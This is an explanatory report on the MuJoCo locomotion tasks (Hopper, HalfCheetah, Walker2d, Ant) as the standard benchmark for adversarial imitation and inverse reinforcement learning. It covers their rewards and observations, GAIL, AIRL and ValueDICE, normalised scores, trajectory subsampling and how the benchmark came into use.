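# MuJoCo locomotion tasks as the standard test for adversarial imitation and inverse reinforcement learning

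## What are the MuJoCo locomotion tasks, and what do imitation and reward-learning methods do in them?

The MuJoCo locomotion tasks are a small set of simulated running problems in which a program controls the joints of a simple robot and earns reward mostly for moving forward. They come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Since 2016, researchers have also used them to test methods that receive no reward and instead learn from recordings of a competent runner.

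Some of these methods do imitation learning, which produces a policy, a rule that maps what the robot senses to what its motors do. Others do inverse reinforcement learning, which produces a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour and can then be used to train a policy. Researchers usually use these methods because people often cannot write down the reward they want. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) give "socially acceptable" behaviour as an example of something hard to specify, and warn that a naively written reward can produce unintended behaviour.

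The reward for running forward fits on one line, so there is little practical need to infer it. These tasks are still convenient for testing inference methods, because the researcher can hide the known reward while the method learns and then use it to score the result.

### Four robots and their rewards

MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, is a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and collide. DeepMind acquired it in October 2021 and made it open source in 2022. OpenAI distributed the running tasks in Gym, its library of test environments, and the Farama Foundation now maintains the successor library, Gymnasium. Gymnasium's overview page, *MuJoCo*, lists eleven tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid stand up. Imitation research mostly uses four of them and sometimes adds the running humanoid.

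Hopper is a single leg that can move only in a vertical plane. It has a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, with a motor at each of the three hinges between them. Walker2d adds a second leg, which makes seven body parts and six motors. HalfCheetah also moves only in a vertical plane. It has one back leg and one front leg, with motors at the thigh, shin and foot of each. Ant is the only one of the four that moves in three dimensions. It has a torso and four two-part legs with eight motors, stands 75 cm tall and weighs about 911 grams. In all four tasks, an action is a list of torques between −1 and 1, one per motor.

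The rewards and fall limits in the table are the current defaults from the Farama Foundation's pages *Hopper*, *Half Cheetah*, *Walker2D* and *Ant*. The dimensions are for the 2016 versions and come from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016).

| Task | Observation | Action | True reward per step | The episode ends early if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | Δx/Δt + 1 − 0.001‖a‖² | the torso drops to 0.7 m or tilts by 0.2 radians |
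| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | Δx/Δt − 0.1‖a‖² | never |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | Δx/Δt + 1 − 0.001‖a‖² | the torso leaves the range 0.8–2.0 m or tilts by more than 1 radian |
| Ant | 111 | 8 | Δx/Δt + 1 − 0.5‖a‖² − 0.0005‖F‖² | the torso leaves the range 0.2–1.0 m |

Here Δx is the distance the body moved forward during the step, and Δt is the length of the step in simulated time, which is 0.008 seconds for Hopper and Walker2d and 0.05 seconds for HalfCheetah and Ant. Δx/Δt is therefore the average forward speed in metres per second. The +1 is a bonus for every step on which the robot is still upright ("healthy", in the documentation). The vector a holds the torques, and F holds the contact forces on Ant's body parts, with each entry clipped to between −1 and 1. The squared bars mean the sum of the squared entries.

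The return is the sum of these rewards over one episode. Each step begins where the previous one ended, so the forward terms add up to the total distance covered divided by Δt. In HalfCheetah, the expert that Ho and Ermon trained had a mean return of 4463.46. An episode of 1,000 steps lasts 50 simulated seconds, and the control cost can only lower the return, so on average the robot must have covered at least 223 metres, at about 4.5 metres per second. The formula has no term for gait, so a cheetah sliding on its back at that speed would earn the same forward reward.

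With every torque at its limit, the control cost per step is 0.003 in Hopper, 0.006 in Walker2d, 0.6 in HalfCheetah and 4 in Ant. It is negligible in the first two tasks, but in Ant it can exceed the bonus for staying upright. Torques drawn uniformly at random incur an average control cost of 1.33 per step in Ant, against a bonus of 1. This probably explains why Ho and Ermon's random policy had a negative mean return in Ant, −69.68. Ant's contact cost is much smaller, at most about 0.04 per step. Version 4 of the task left it out by default, while version 5, the current one, always includes it.

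### What the learner observes, and when an episode ends

The observation consists of positions (the height of the body, the angles of its joints) and the matching velocities. In all four tasks it includes forward velocity but omits horizontal position unless the researcher changes a setting. According to the Farama Foundation's pages, the omission is meant to encourage policies that behave the same way wherever the robot is. The older Gym documentation says instead that horizontal position is omitted because the reward depends on the x-coordinate, and the algorithm is supposed to infer this from the rewards it receives.

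An imitation learner receives no such rewards, but it can do without the position coordinate. The reward measures average speed over a step, and the observation already contains the speed at the start and end of that step. Leaving out position can matter when the reward depends on it. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) describes a variant in which the robot earns reward only at fixed checkpoints along the track, which makes the task partially observable because the observation still omits position. Some experiments add position back to the observation. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) does this in Hopper, increasing the observation from 11 numbers to 12, so that the imitator can infer a hidden variable from the robot's path.

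Only 27 of the 111 numbers in Ant's observation describe the robot's pose and motion. The other 84 are contact forces, six for each of 14 bodies, including the ground. The ground's six entries are always zero, and version 5 drops them, which leaves 105 numbers. Users have also reported that all the contact forces are zero with some combinations of old task and simulator versions, in which case three quarters of the observation carries no information.

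Every episode starts from a fixed pose with a little random noise and stops after 1,000 steps. Hopper, Walker2d and Ant stop sooner if the robot falls, which greatly affects scores because the policy loses any reward it would have earned in the remaining steps. HalfCheetah has no such rule, so an episode runs for the full 1,000 steps even if the policy tips the robot over in the first second.

### Behavioural cloning and GAIL

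The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, in which a neural network learns to predict the expert's action from the state by ordinary supervised learning. Ho and Ermon, who used cloning as a baseline, trained on 70% of the recorded state-action pairs and stopped when the error on the other 30% no longer fell. The method needs no simulator until the final test, but this is also a weakness because errors compound once the robot starts to move. A small error takes it into a state slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, where the next prediction is a little worse. Cloning therefore needs a lot of data to work well.

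Adversarial imitation uses the simulator during training. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), aims to match what they call the occupancy measure: how often a policy visits each combination of state and action, with later visits counting for less. If the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's, then the learner behaves as the expert does, and any reward function at all would give the two the same score. Nobody can compare the two distributions directly from a few thousand samples in dozens of dimensions. GAIL therefore trains a classifier, the discriminator, to do the comparison. Its output D(s, a) is the probability that the action a in state s came from the expert and not from the learner. Training then goes round a loop:

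1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the state-action pairs. For each of the four running tasks Ho and Ermon collected 50,000 pairs per round.
2. Train D to tell these pairs from the expert's. A gradient step raises the average of log D over the expert's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the learner's pairs.
3. Turn D into a reward. Each of the learner's pairs earns −log(1 − D), so a pair with D = 0.9 earns 2.30, one with D = 0.5 earns 0.69, and one with D = 0.1 earns 0.11.
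4. Improve the policy on that reward with a reinforcement learning algorithm, then go back to the simulator. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update.

Ho and Ermon ran GAIL for 500 rounds on each of the four tasks, or 25 million state-action pairs in all. They acknowledged that although GAIL needs few demonstrations, it used about as much simulation as TRPO had used to train the expert from the true reward.

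The reward in this loop changes every round because D does. For a fixed policy, the best possible D at any pair is the expert's share of the visits there, which is the expert's occupancy divided by the sum of the expert's and the learner's. Early in training that share is close to 1 in places the expert visits and the learner does not, so the reward draws the policy towards them. As the policy improves, the share moves towards one half. Ho and Ermon prove that the underlying objective is, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions lie. Their full objective also has a term that favours randomness in the policy, but they set its weight to zero on the running tasks. At the end of a perfect run, D equals 0.5 everywhere and every pair earns the same reward of 0.69. Fu and colleagues conclude that a finished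 GAIL discriminator is useless as a reward function, since it would reward a new policy equally for any action.

Ho and Ermon's paper uses the opposite convention for D. Its D is high for the learner's pairs and low for the expert's, and its policy minimises a cost, log D, whereas the version above maximises a reward. Replacing D with 1 − D converts one form into the other. Fu and colleagues reverse the terms in their background section, where they give the policy's reward as log(1 − D) − log D with a discriminator that is high for the expert. That reward would train the policy to avoid the expert's behaviour. Their algorithm has the terms in the right order.

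### How AIRL changes the discriminator

Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that survives training. Their method, AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), keeps GAIL's loop and changes the form of D. In GAIL the network outputs D directly. In AIRL the network outputs a number f(s, a), and D follows from that number and from π(a|s), the probability that the current policy gives to the action:

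D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

The policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D). With this form of D, D/(1 − D) equals exp(f)/π, so the reward is f − log π. Here f serves as the learned reward. The −log π term is a bonus for actions to which the policy currently assigns low probability, and it keeps the policy from settling too early on one way of moving.

At the end of a perfect run, D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL. Here, though, that requires exp(f) to equal the expert's action probability, so f is not constant. If the expert chooses between two actions in some state with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, f ends at −0.22 for the common action and −1.61 for the rare one, and a new policy could learn the expert's preference from f alone.

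What f has captured at that point is which action the expert prefers in each state, which is not the same as what the expert is trying to achieve. Many different rewards lead to the same behaviour, and demonstrations alone do not single one out. Fu and colleagues therefore give f more structure when they want a reward to carry over to a changed robot:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. g is the reward to keep, and h captures the part of f that reflects only how promising a state is for this particular robot and world. Fu and colleagues also let the reward depend on the action in their ordinary imitation tests, where nothing changes between training and testing.

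### The standard test

Researchers first use reinforcement learning to train an expert program on a reward that the learner will never see. Ho and Ermon used TRPO for this, as did Fu and colleagues. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* used soft actor-critic, a later algorithm, and trained for ten million steps. *SD2AIL* (2025), which tests on "four classic MuJoCo tasks", refers to "human expert demonstrations", but the word "human" looks like a mistake, because its expert score for Ant is 4228 and Ho and Ermon's TRPO expert averaged 4228.37.

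The researchers then run the expert and record its behavior. Ho and Ermon gave their learners 4, 11, 18 or 25 trajectories in the four running tasks, each thinned to about 50 state-action pairs. Fu and colleagues gave theirs 50 demonstrations. Recent papers often use fewer. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) uses a single trajectory for each running task. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), an inverse reinforcement learning method that takes its set-up and demonstrations from GAIL, uses one or ten. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives its learner one trajectory of the expert's states without the actions, and its counterpart of the discriminator compares pairs of successive states.

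The researchers then hide the reward from the learner. The learner has the demonstrations and, unless the method uses only recorded data, the simulator, which returns the next observation but no measure of how well the robot is doing. Fu and colleagues say this setup stands in for practical cases where someone wants to use reinforcement learning without engineering a reward by hand.

After training, researchers run the learner's policy for a number of episodes (50 in Ho and Ermon's case) and report its mean return under the true reward, which was hidden from the learner during training. This return does not measure how closely the learner's movements resemble the expert's. A learner with a different gait would score the same if it covered the same ground with the same effort. The test also doesn't require researchers to examine the learned reward, even when the method is designed to produce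 one. Ho and Ermon observed that inverse reinforcement learning in general is usually judged by how good the resulting actions are, and they used this to argue for skipping the reward and learning the policy directly.

### The normalised score

Raw returns are hard to read across tasks, since 3,500 is about what the expert gets in Hopper and about half of what it gets in Walker2d. Most papers therefore rescale them:

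normalised score = (return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

On the normalised scale, a policy that acts at random scores 0 and the expert scores 1. In Ho and Ermon's Hopper experiment, the random policy had an average return of 14.47 and the expert 3571.38. Behavioural cloning with 11 trajectories averaged 1025.84, so its normalised score is (1025.84 − 14.47) / (3571.38 − 14.47), or 0.28.

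Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1. GAIL, trained on the same 11 trajectories, averaged 3615.00, slightly better than the expert, and so scores 1.01. Behavioral cloning on HalfCheetah with four trajectories averaged −493.62, well below the random policy's −282.43, and so scores −0.04.

*D4RL* (2020), a widely used collection of recorded data for reinforcement learning, multiplies the same fraction by 100 and fixes the random and expert returns for each task, so that all its users divide by the same number. For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists these returns as −280.18 and 12135.0. The random return is nearly the same on both scales, but D4RL's expert return is much higher. Ho and Ermon's HalfCheetah expert, which scores 1 by definition on its own scale, would score 38 out of 100 on D4RL's.

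## How did Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker and Ant become the standard test?

Reinforcement learning researchers were already using the four running tasks before anyone tested imitation on them. The tasks were built on MuJoCo, a physics engine that Emanuel Todorov, Tom Erez and Yuval Tassa presented in 2012 for model-based control, in which a program plans ahead using a model of the robot's dynamics. Most of the methods in this report instead try actions in the simulator and learn from the results.

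### A benchmark for reinforcement learning

Most of the robots are older than MuJoCo. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, cite work on one-legged hopping from 1984, the walker from 1991, the half-cheetah from 2007 and the ant from 2015. They included these robots in a suite of 31 tasks because researchers in continuous control, where an action is a list of numbers rather than a choice from a fixed set, lacked a common benchmark, which made progress hard to measure. Researchers working on discrete actions already had a collection of Atari games.

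The suite had five basic problems such as balancing a pole, fifteen variants of these with poor sensors, delays or changing physics, and seven locomotion tasks (the number is given as six in the text, but seven are listed). In the other four tasks, a swimming robot or the ant had to gather food or find its way through a maze. Duan and colleagues simulated the simplest problems in Box2D, a free two-dimensional engine. They used MuJoCo for locomotion because it models contacts better, which matters a great deal for robots that run by pushing against the floor. MuJoCo was not yet open source, but researchers evidently adopted it anyway.

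Their results showed that the locomotion tasks were difficult but solvable. A policy could easily get stuck standing still or diving slowly forward. The cross-entropy method, which perturbs a policy at random and keeps the best versions, averaged a return of 63 in Hopper and 49 in Ant over all of training. TRPO, the algorithm that later trained Ho and Ermon's experts, averaged 1183 and 730. Every algorithm did poorly on the maze and food tasks, and most average returns were zero even after 500 iterations and an extensive search over settings.

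An imitation experiment needs an expert to imitate. By 2016, TRPO could train one for Hopper or Ant, but not for an ant in a maze. This probably influenced which tasks imitation researchers chose, although Duan and colleagues were not writing about imitation.

OpenAI then made the tasks easy to use. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) describes a library in which every task has the same interface. One call starts an episode, and another takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and a flag that marks the end of the episode. The robot tasks run on MuJoCo, and OpenAI adapted a few of them from the suite of Duan and colleagues. Each task has a version number that goes up whenever its behaviour changes, because scores from before and after a change are not comparable. Ho and Ermon used Hopper-v1, for example.

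Brockman and colleagues also recognised that researchers could tune a reinforcement learning method on the same task used to evaluate it. In supervised learning, benchmark organisers can guard against this by hiding the answers to a test set, but reinforcement learning has no easy equivalent. They therefore asked users to publish their code and a write-up so that others could judge whether a method had overfitted. Imitation researchers who adopted Gym's tasks faced the same problem.

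In January 2018, *DeepMind Control Suite* called Gym's continuous-control tasks the "de-facto benchmark in continuous RL". The paper introduced a rival set of tasks with a common reward structure, so that researchers could average scores across the whole suite.

### Earlier tests of inverse reinforcement learning

Before 2016, researchers mostly tested inverse reinforcement learning on problems small enough to solve exactly, or on behaviour for which they had designed the relevant features by hand. Ho and Ermon mention two successes, predicting the routes of taxi drivers and planning the footsteps of a four-legged robot. One reason researchers used small problems was the amount of computation required. A typical algorithm started with an estimated reward, ran reinforcement learning on it, adjusted the estimate based on the resulting behaviour and repeated the process. Each adjustment needed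 a complete reinforcement learning run, which is practical on a small grid but not on a simulated robot that needs millions of steps.

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon first tackled this cost with Jayesh Gupta. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, replaced the complete run with a single TRPO step. Their method finds the cost function, within a fixed class, that makes the current policy look worst compared with the expert. It then improves the policy slightly against that cost and repeats. (A cost is a reward with its sign reversed.) The aim is a policy π that does at least as well as the expert under every cost in the class:

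minimise over π: max over c of (expected cost of π under c − expected cost of the expert under c)

The largest gap in expected cost between the policy and the expert depends on the class of costs allowed. Ho and colleagues used two classes that earlier researchers had proposed, both based on hand-chosen features of the state and action. In feature expectation matching, a cost is any weighted sum of the features whose squared weights sum to at most 1. The largest gap then equals the distance between the policy's average features and the expert's. In game-theoretic apprenticeship learning, the weights must be nonnegative and sum to 1, so the largest gap is the gap on the single feature that is worst for the policy.

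The four kinds of problem on which they tested the method show what was available at the time:

- In grids of 64 by 64 cells they could compare their policies with a global optimum from linear programming, and reached at least 98% of its performance. On a larger grid of 65,536 cells their method took about 4 minutes, against 10 for linear programming.
- In a small navigation problem on a plane, their policies matched a method that had full knowledge of the dynamics.
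- In a world of moving targets, the learner steered towards some targets and away from others, with up to 102 numbers in its observation.
- In a driving simulator, the learner imitated human drivers from 610 sensor readings.

None of these was a good test for a neural network that learns a reward. A grid of 4,096 cells is small enough to handle with a table, so success there is weak evidence that a network can generalise. In the moving-target world, the true cost was a weighted sum of the same features that the learner received, so the learner had nothing to gain from a richer class of costs. Fu and colleagues similarly criticise a 2015 method that did use neural networks to represent costs, because its developers evaluated it only on domains simple enough to solve by standard planning.

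The driving problem was closer to practical use, but the human drivers had no known reward that could be used to score an imitator. Ho and colleagues therefore compared average speeds and the time spent behind and in front of other cars. The human "evasive" driver averaged 149.5 km/h and the imitator 110.4 km/h, but they spent almost the same time behind another car, 4.5 and 4.6 seconds. Ho and colleagues concluded that the imitated driving resembled the original. Another reader could disagree because of the 39 km/h difference, and the experiment had no way to determine who was right.

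The paper ends by suggesting that exact imitation might be possible with a class of cost functions rich enough to distinguish any two patterns of behaviour. GAIL's discriminator provided such a class later that year.

### GAIL's experiment

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine tasks from Gym. Three were classic control problems: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) and driving an underpowered car up a hill (Mountain Car). The other six, which used MuJoCo, were the four running tasks, the running humanoid, and Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm must touch a target.

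"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested each method on datasets of different sizes from the TRPO experts to find out how few demonstrations each one needed. The datasets held 4 to 25 trajectories for each of the four running tasks, 1, 4, 7 or 10 for the classic problems, 4, 11 or 18 for Reacher, and 80, 160 or 240 for the humanoid. The paper also thinned the trajectories, which makes behavioral cloning much harder.

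The baselines for GAIL were behavioural cloning and the two algorithms from the earlier paper with Gupta, feature expectation matching (FEM) and game-theoretic apprenticeship learning (GTAL). All the policies used the same network architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 units. GAIL, FEM and GTAL, which used the simulator, each received the same number of steps in it. Each method had 75 million steps for the humanoid, three times as many as for each of the four running tasks.

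The table gives the mean returns on the four running tasks, rounded to whole numbers. Each mean appears to come from a single trained policy. The last column is GAIL's normalised score.

| Task (expert's return) | Trajectories | Cloning | FEM | GTAL | GAIL | GAIL, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (3571) | 4 | 51 | 3572 | 3065 | 3614 | 1.01 |
| | 11 | 1026 | 3572 | 3503 | 3615 | 1.01 |
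| | 18 | 1949 | 3231 | 3201 | 3601 | 1.01 |
| | 25 | 3384 | 3331 | 3459 | 3561 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah (4463) | 4 | −494 | 734 | 1008 | 4516 | 1.01 |
| | 11 | 638 | −375 | 226 | 4281 | 0.96 |
| | 18 | 2705 | 344 | 1084 | 4749 | 1.06 |
| | 25 | 3719 | 502 | 870 | 4840 | 1.08 |
| Walker (6717) | 4 | 32 | 3648 | 4946 | 4878 | 0.73 |
| | 11 | 5947 | 4723 | 6139 | 6850 | 1.02 |
| | 18 | 1264 | 4184 | 5289 | 6965 | 1.04 |
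| | 25 | 1599 | 4368 | 4688 | 6832 | 1.02 |
| Ant (4228) | 4 | 1612 | −2053 | −5744 | 3187 | 0.76 |
| | 11 | 3066 | −4463 | −6252 | 3307 | 0.79 |
| | 18 | 2597 | −5149 | −3067 | 3034 | 0.72 |
| | 25 | 3236 | −5122 | −3271 | 4133 | 0.98 |

With four trajectories, GAIL matched the expert on Hopper and HalfCheetah and reached about three quarters of the expert's score on Walker and Ant, while cloning did no better than a random policy on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker. With 25 trajectories, cloning had almost caught up on Hopper, with a normalised score of 0.95, and reached 0.84 on HalfCheetah.

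GAIL's advantage is less consistent than it appears from these results. On Ant with 11 trajectories, GAIL scored only slightly higher than cloning, 0.79 to 0.73. On Walker, cloning scored 0.89 with 11 trajectories but only 0.19 with 18. This drop is more likely due to variation between training runs than to the extra data, which came from the same expert. If so, one run for each task and dataset size is weak evidence about the method.

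The two older algorithms had uneven results. With four trajectories, FEM matched the expert on Hopper and GTAL slightly outperformed GAIL on Walker. On HalfCheetah neither exceeded about a quarter of the expert's return, and on Ant both did far worse than random actions. Ho and Ermon attribute this to the restricted class of cost functions, because average features can match when the behaviour does not. For example, if the only feature were the angle of one joint, a leg swinging evenly either side of vertical would have the same average as one held still at vertical. A discriminator can detect any difference that its network can represent.

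The five remaining tasks help explain why the running tasks became the standard. The classic problems were too easy. On Cartpole, GAIL, FEM and GTAL all reached the maximum return of 200 from a single trajectory. Ho and Ermon write that GAIL always beat the baselines on the three classic problems, but in their results the methods tie on Cartpole and FEM is slightly ahead in several of the other comparisons.

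On Reacher, GAIL did worse than cloning. With four trajectories, cloning had a mean return of −10.97, while GAIL's was −67.23, worse than the random policy's −43.21. GAIL improved somewhat when Ho and Ermon added a bonus for randomness in the policy, but cloning stayed well ahead with four trajectories. GAIL's clearest win was on the humanoid, where it slightly exceeded the expert's return of 9575 at every dataset size, while cloning did not reach 60% of the expert's score even with 240 trajectories. But the humanoid also needed three times as much simulation and at least 80 demonstrations, which made it a demanding test to repeat.

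### Why other researchers copied the set-up

Fu and colleagues concede that their imitation test of AIRL "can be regarded as 'testing on the training set'", because nothing changes between learning and scoring. They ran it anyway because it matched Ho and Ermon's settings and let them show that a method that recovers a reward could imitate about as well as GAIL. Their task list differed from Ho and Ermon's, with Ant and HalfCheetah but a pendulum and a swimming robot in place of Hopper and Walker, so the choice of robots was not yet fixed in 2017.

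In *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019) reused Ho and Ermon's recorded demonstrations and ran the original GAIL code to produce their results for GAIL and behavioral cloning. By then they could refer to "the standard MuJoCo environments" without explanation.

Unlike GAIL, their own method, ValueDICE, does not need fresh simulation in every round. It rewrites the comparison between learner and expert so that training needs only the expert's data and a sample of starting states, though in practice it also uses a small share of stored experience from earlier in training. Kostrikov and colleagues tested it with one and with ten expert trajectories, using ten random seeds, and plotted the return against the number of simulator steps. GAIL made no progress within the steps plotted. Researchers were now competing to use few simulator steps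 instead of few demonstrations, but they kept the same tasks and experts.

Kostrikov and colleagues found that cloning, too, could recover the expert's performance from ten trajectories, whereas Ho and Ermon's cloned policy had scored only 0.28 on Hopper with 11. Other details of the set-up, besides the number of trajectories, must therefore affect whether cloning fails.

Other reasons are inferences from what the set-up offered. The most important is probably the known reward, which let imitation researchers using Gym give every policy a single score that needed no interpretation, unlike the speeds and following times in the driving test. Anyone with a computer could also train an expert and record as many demonstrations as they liked, without recruiting human drivers or repairing a robot. Duan and colleagues had similarly preferred simulation to hardware for reinforcement learning because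 it saves time and makes results easier to reproduce.

GAIL's results also made the tasks attractive for testing new methods. With four expert trajectories, the gap between behavioral cloning and the expert covered almost the whole scale on three of the four tasks, so an improvement would be easy to see. Researchers could also compare a new method with the published scores of four others. Reviewers presumably wanted such comparisons, and a paper that used different tasks would have had to rerun every earlier method to provide them. Once a few papers had used the same robots, later papers had more reason to use them.

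Personal connections may have helped at the start. John Schulman helped build the tasks as a co-author of the 2016 benchmark and the Gym paper, and he was the lead developer of TRPO, the algorithm that solved them. Ho and his co-authors, who moved imitation learning onto these robots, thank him for conversations about TRPO in the first of their 2016 papers and for assistance and advice in the second.

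### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these tasks a decade later. The papers below show how many different kinds of method are tested on them, but not what share of imitation research uses the tasks.

Among the 2025 papers, SD2AIL tests an adversarial method, *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* tests methods that learn an explicit reward, and BiCQL-ML learns a reward from recorded data.

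The 2026 papers keep the robots but change the information that the learner receives. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* withholds the expert's actions, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* hides a variable. Ho and Ermon's experiment did neither, but a researcher can make either change by editing only the observations or the recordings. This flexibility is probably another reason the tasks have lasted.

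Some of the original data may also still be in use. BiCQL-ML takes its demonstrations from GAIL, and the matching expert scores for Ant suggest that SD2AIL also used the 2016 demonstrations, or at least took its reference score from the same expert.

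## Why are expert trajectories thinned out, and how few demonstrations are enough?

Behavioural cloning did much better in Kostrikov and colleagues' experiments than in Ho and Ermon's, and much of the difference probably comes from how much of each trajectory the learner received. Ho and Ermon discarded about 95% of each trajectory before training. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking ValueDice*, a re-examination of Kostrikov and colleagues' results, that those experiments used complete trajectories.

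### How subsampling works

Subsampling means keeping only every k-th state-action pair of a trajectory, and k is usually 20. A full expert episode has 1,000 pairs. The researcher picks one of the first 20 at random and keeps it and every 20th pair after it, which leaves 50. In HalfCheetah, where a step lasts 0.05 seconds, the remaining pairs are one second apart. In Hopper and Walker2d the gap is 0.16 seconds.

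Four of Ho and Ermon's thinned trajectories therefore contain about 200 pairs, whereas four complete ones would contain 4,000. Their largest datasets for the running tasks have 25 trajectories each, or about 1,250 pairs, which is not much more than a single complete run. A paper that reports learning from one complete demonstration may therefore have used five times as much data as a paper that reports learning from four thinned ones.

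Counting pairs instead of trajectories reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. A thousand thinned pairs from 20 runs are more varied than a thousand consecutive pairs from one run, which all follow from a single start, but the thinned pairs never include two neighbouring steps.

Thinning makes the task harder, which is presumably why researchers do it. If the simplest method already matches the expert, a better method can't show an advantage. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) applies this idea more directly by using, for each task, the smallest amount of expert data from which the baseline inverse reinforcement learning methods could still learn. That was 50 pairs in Ant, 100 in Humanoid and 600 in Hopper. Hopper needed the most data even though its observation has only 11 numbers, so a robot's complexity is a poor guide to how many demonstrations it needs.

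### Why thinning hurts cloning more than adversarial imitation

A cloned policy learns only from the recorded state-action pairs. If a researcher keeps one pair in every 20, the network has to interpolate across wider gaps, so it makes larger errors, which then compound. The policy never learns to recover from these errors because cloning involves no practice in the environment.

GAIL receives the same thinned data but uses it to judge states that the learner itself reaches in the simulator. Suppose the learner's hopper leans too far forward. The expert rarely leans like that, so the discriminator's output is low and so is the reward. Reinforcement learning maximises the sum of later rewards, and an action that brings the torso upright leads to a higher sum than one that lets it fall. The learner can therefore learn to recover from a lean even if no demonstration shows it.

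Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrated this pull towards the expert's states in a toy world where the states form a ring and the learner can step clockwise or anticlockwise. The demonstrations covered only states 0, 1 and 2. ValueDICE, their adversarial method, learned to go to states 1 and 2 from anywhere on the ring and then alternate between them. A cloned policy would have had no data on the states outside the demonstrations.

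*Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. There are two good states, A and B, and a bad state with no way out. An episode lasts two steps and starts in A or B with equal probability. In a good state, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and leads to A or B at random, while the only other action earns 0 and leads to the bad state. The learner receives two demonstrations, which both happen to start in A. One then stays in A and the other moves to B, so the demonstrations never show what the expert does in B at the first step.

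The cloned policy has to guess there. Half of all episodes start in B and half of the guesses are wrong, so a quarter of episodes lose both rewards. The policy averages a total reward of 1.5, compared with the expert's 2.

The adversarial learner in this example adds up the absolute differences between how often it and the demonstrations visit each state-action pair at each step. Let β be the probability that it takes the expert's action in B at the first step. The first-step differences add up to 1 whatever β is, because the learner cannot choose where it starts. The second-step differences add up to 1 − β, because a wrong action leads to the bad state, where the expert never goes. The total, 2 − β, is smallest when β = 1, so minimizing it leads the learner to the expert's action in a situation that the demonstrations do not cover. This requires information about where each action leads.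 Xu and colleagues assume that the learner has it, but on the running tasks the learner has to get it from the simulator.

### Cloning from one complete trajectory

In Kostrikov and colleagues' experiment, cloning usually failed to match the expert when given a single trajectory. ValueDICE did at least as well as DAC (discriminator-actor-critic), an earlier adversarial method that reuses stored experience, on every task except Walker2d, where it ended up slightly worse. Even without the simulator, when it had only the same single trajectory as cloning, ValueDICE did better than cloning. This is puzzling, because adversarial imitation gets its advantage from practice in the simulator.

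Li and colleagues reproduced this result with five random seeds and then looked for the cause. They first showed that the two methods are similar when there is no simulator. ValueDICE's objective then covers only the states in the demonstrations, so it gives the policy no guidance in other states. For a simplified case with a finite number of states and no weight on future rewards, they proved that copying the recorded actions is an optimal solution to that objective.

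Li and colleagues found a better explanation in the training curves. Cloning did well early in training and then got worse, which is a sign of overfitting. The network fits the recorded pairs more closely but does worse on the states between them. Li and colleagues added weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights. Even with a small penalty, cloning nearly matched the expert from one complete trajectory and did as well as ValueDICE. ValueDICE already included a penalty on its policy network and performed poorly without it.

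Li and colleagues also changed the form of the cloned policy. The policy in the ValueDICE paper computed both an average action and a spread around it from the same hidden layers. Their policy outputs a single action and is trained on the squared error. They report that the older version performs very badly. Kostrikov and colleagues say that in the comparison without a simulator they gave cloning the same penalty as ValueDICE, so a lack of regularisation cannot fully explain why their cloning failed. The form of the policy probably explains much of the rest. If so, some of the evidence that cloning fails with one demonstration is about one way of implementing it.

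The ValueDICE paper has no results for thinned data, so Li and colleagues ran that experiment. They kept every 20th state-action pair from ten trajectories, about 500 pairs in total, and gave the learners access to the simulator. ValueDICE failed and DAC still worked, reversing their ranking on complete trajectories. Li and colleagues attribute ValueDICE's failure to unstable training. DAC stabilizes its training with a target network, a slowly updated copy of the network that estimates future reward, and ValueDICE does not use one. They argue that the instability doesn't show with complete trajectories because ValueDICE then behaves much like cloning, which doesn't have this problem.

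A researcher would prefer ValueDICE after testing only on complete trajectories, but DAC after testing only on thinned ones. In either case, the researcher could not tell from the return alone that this preference depended on the choice of data.

### Why one trajectory can be enough

Li and colleagues attribute behavioral cloning's success to two properties of the tasks. The simulator is almost deterministic, so the same torques in the same state lead to the same next state. Every episode also starts from nearly the same pose.

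If the starting pose were exactly the same each time, a policy that had memorised the recording could repeat its actions and pass through the same states to the end. It would never reach an unfamiliar state, so its errors could not compound. Even a program that ignored the robot's sensors and played back the recorded torques in order would earn the expert's full return.

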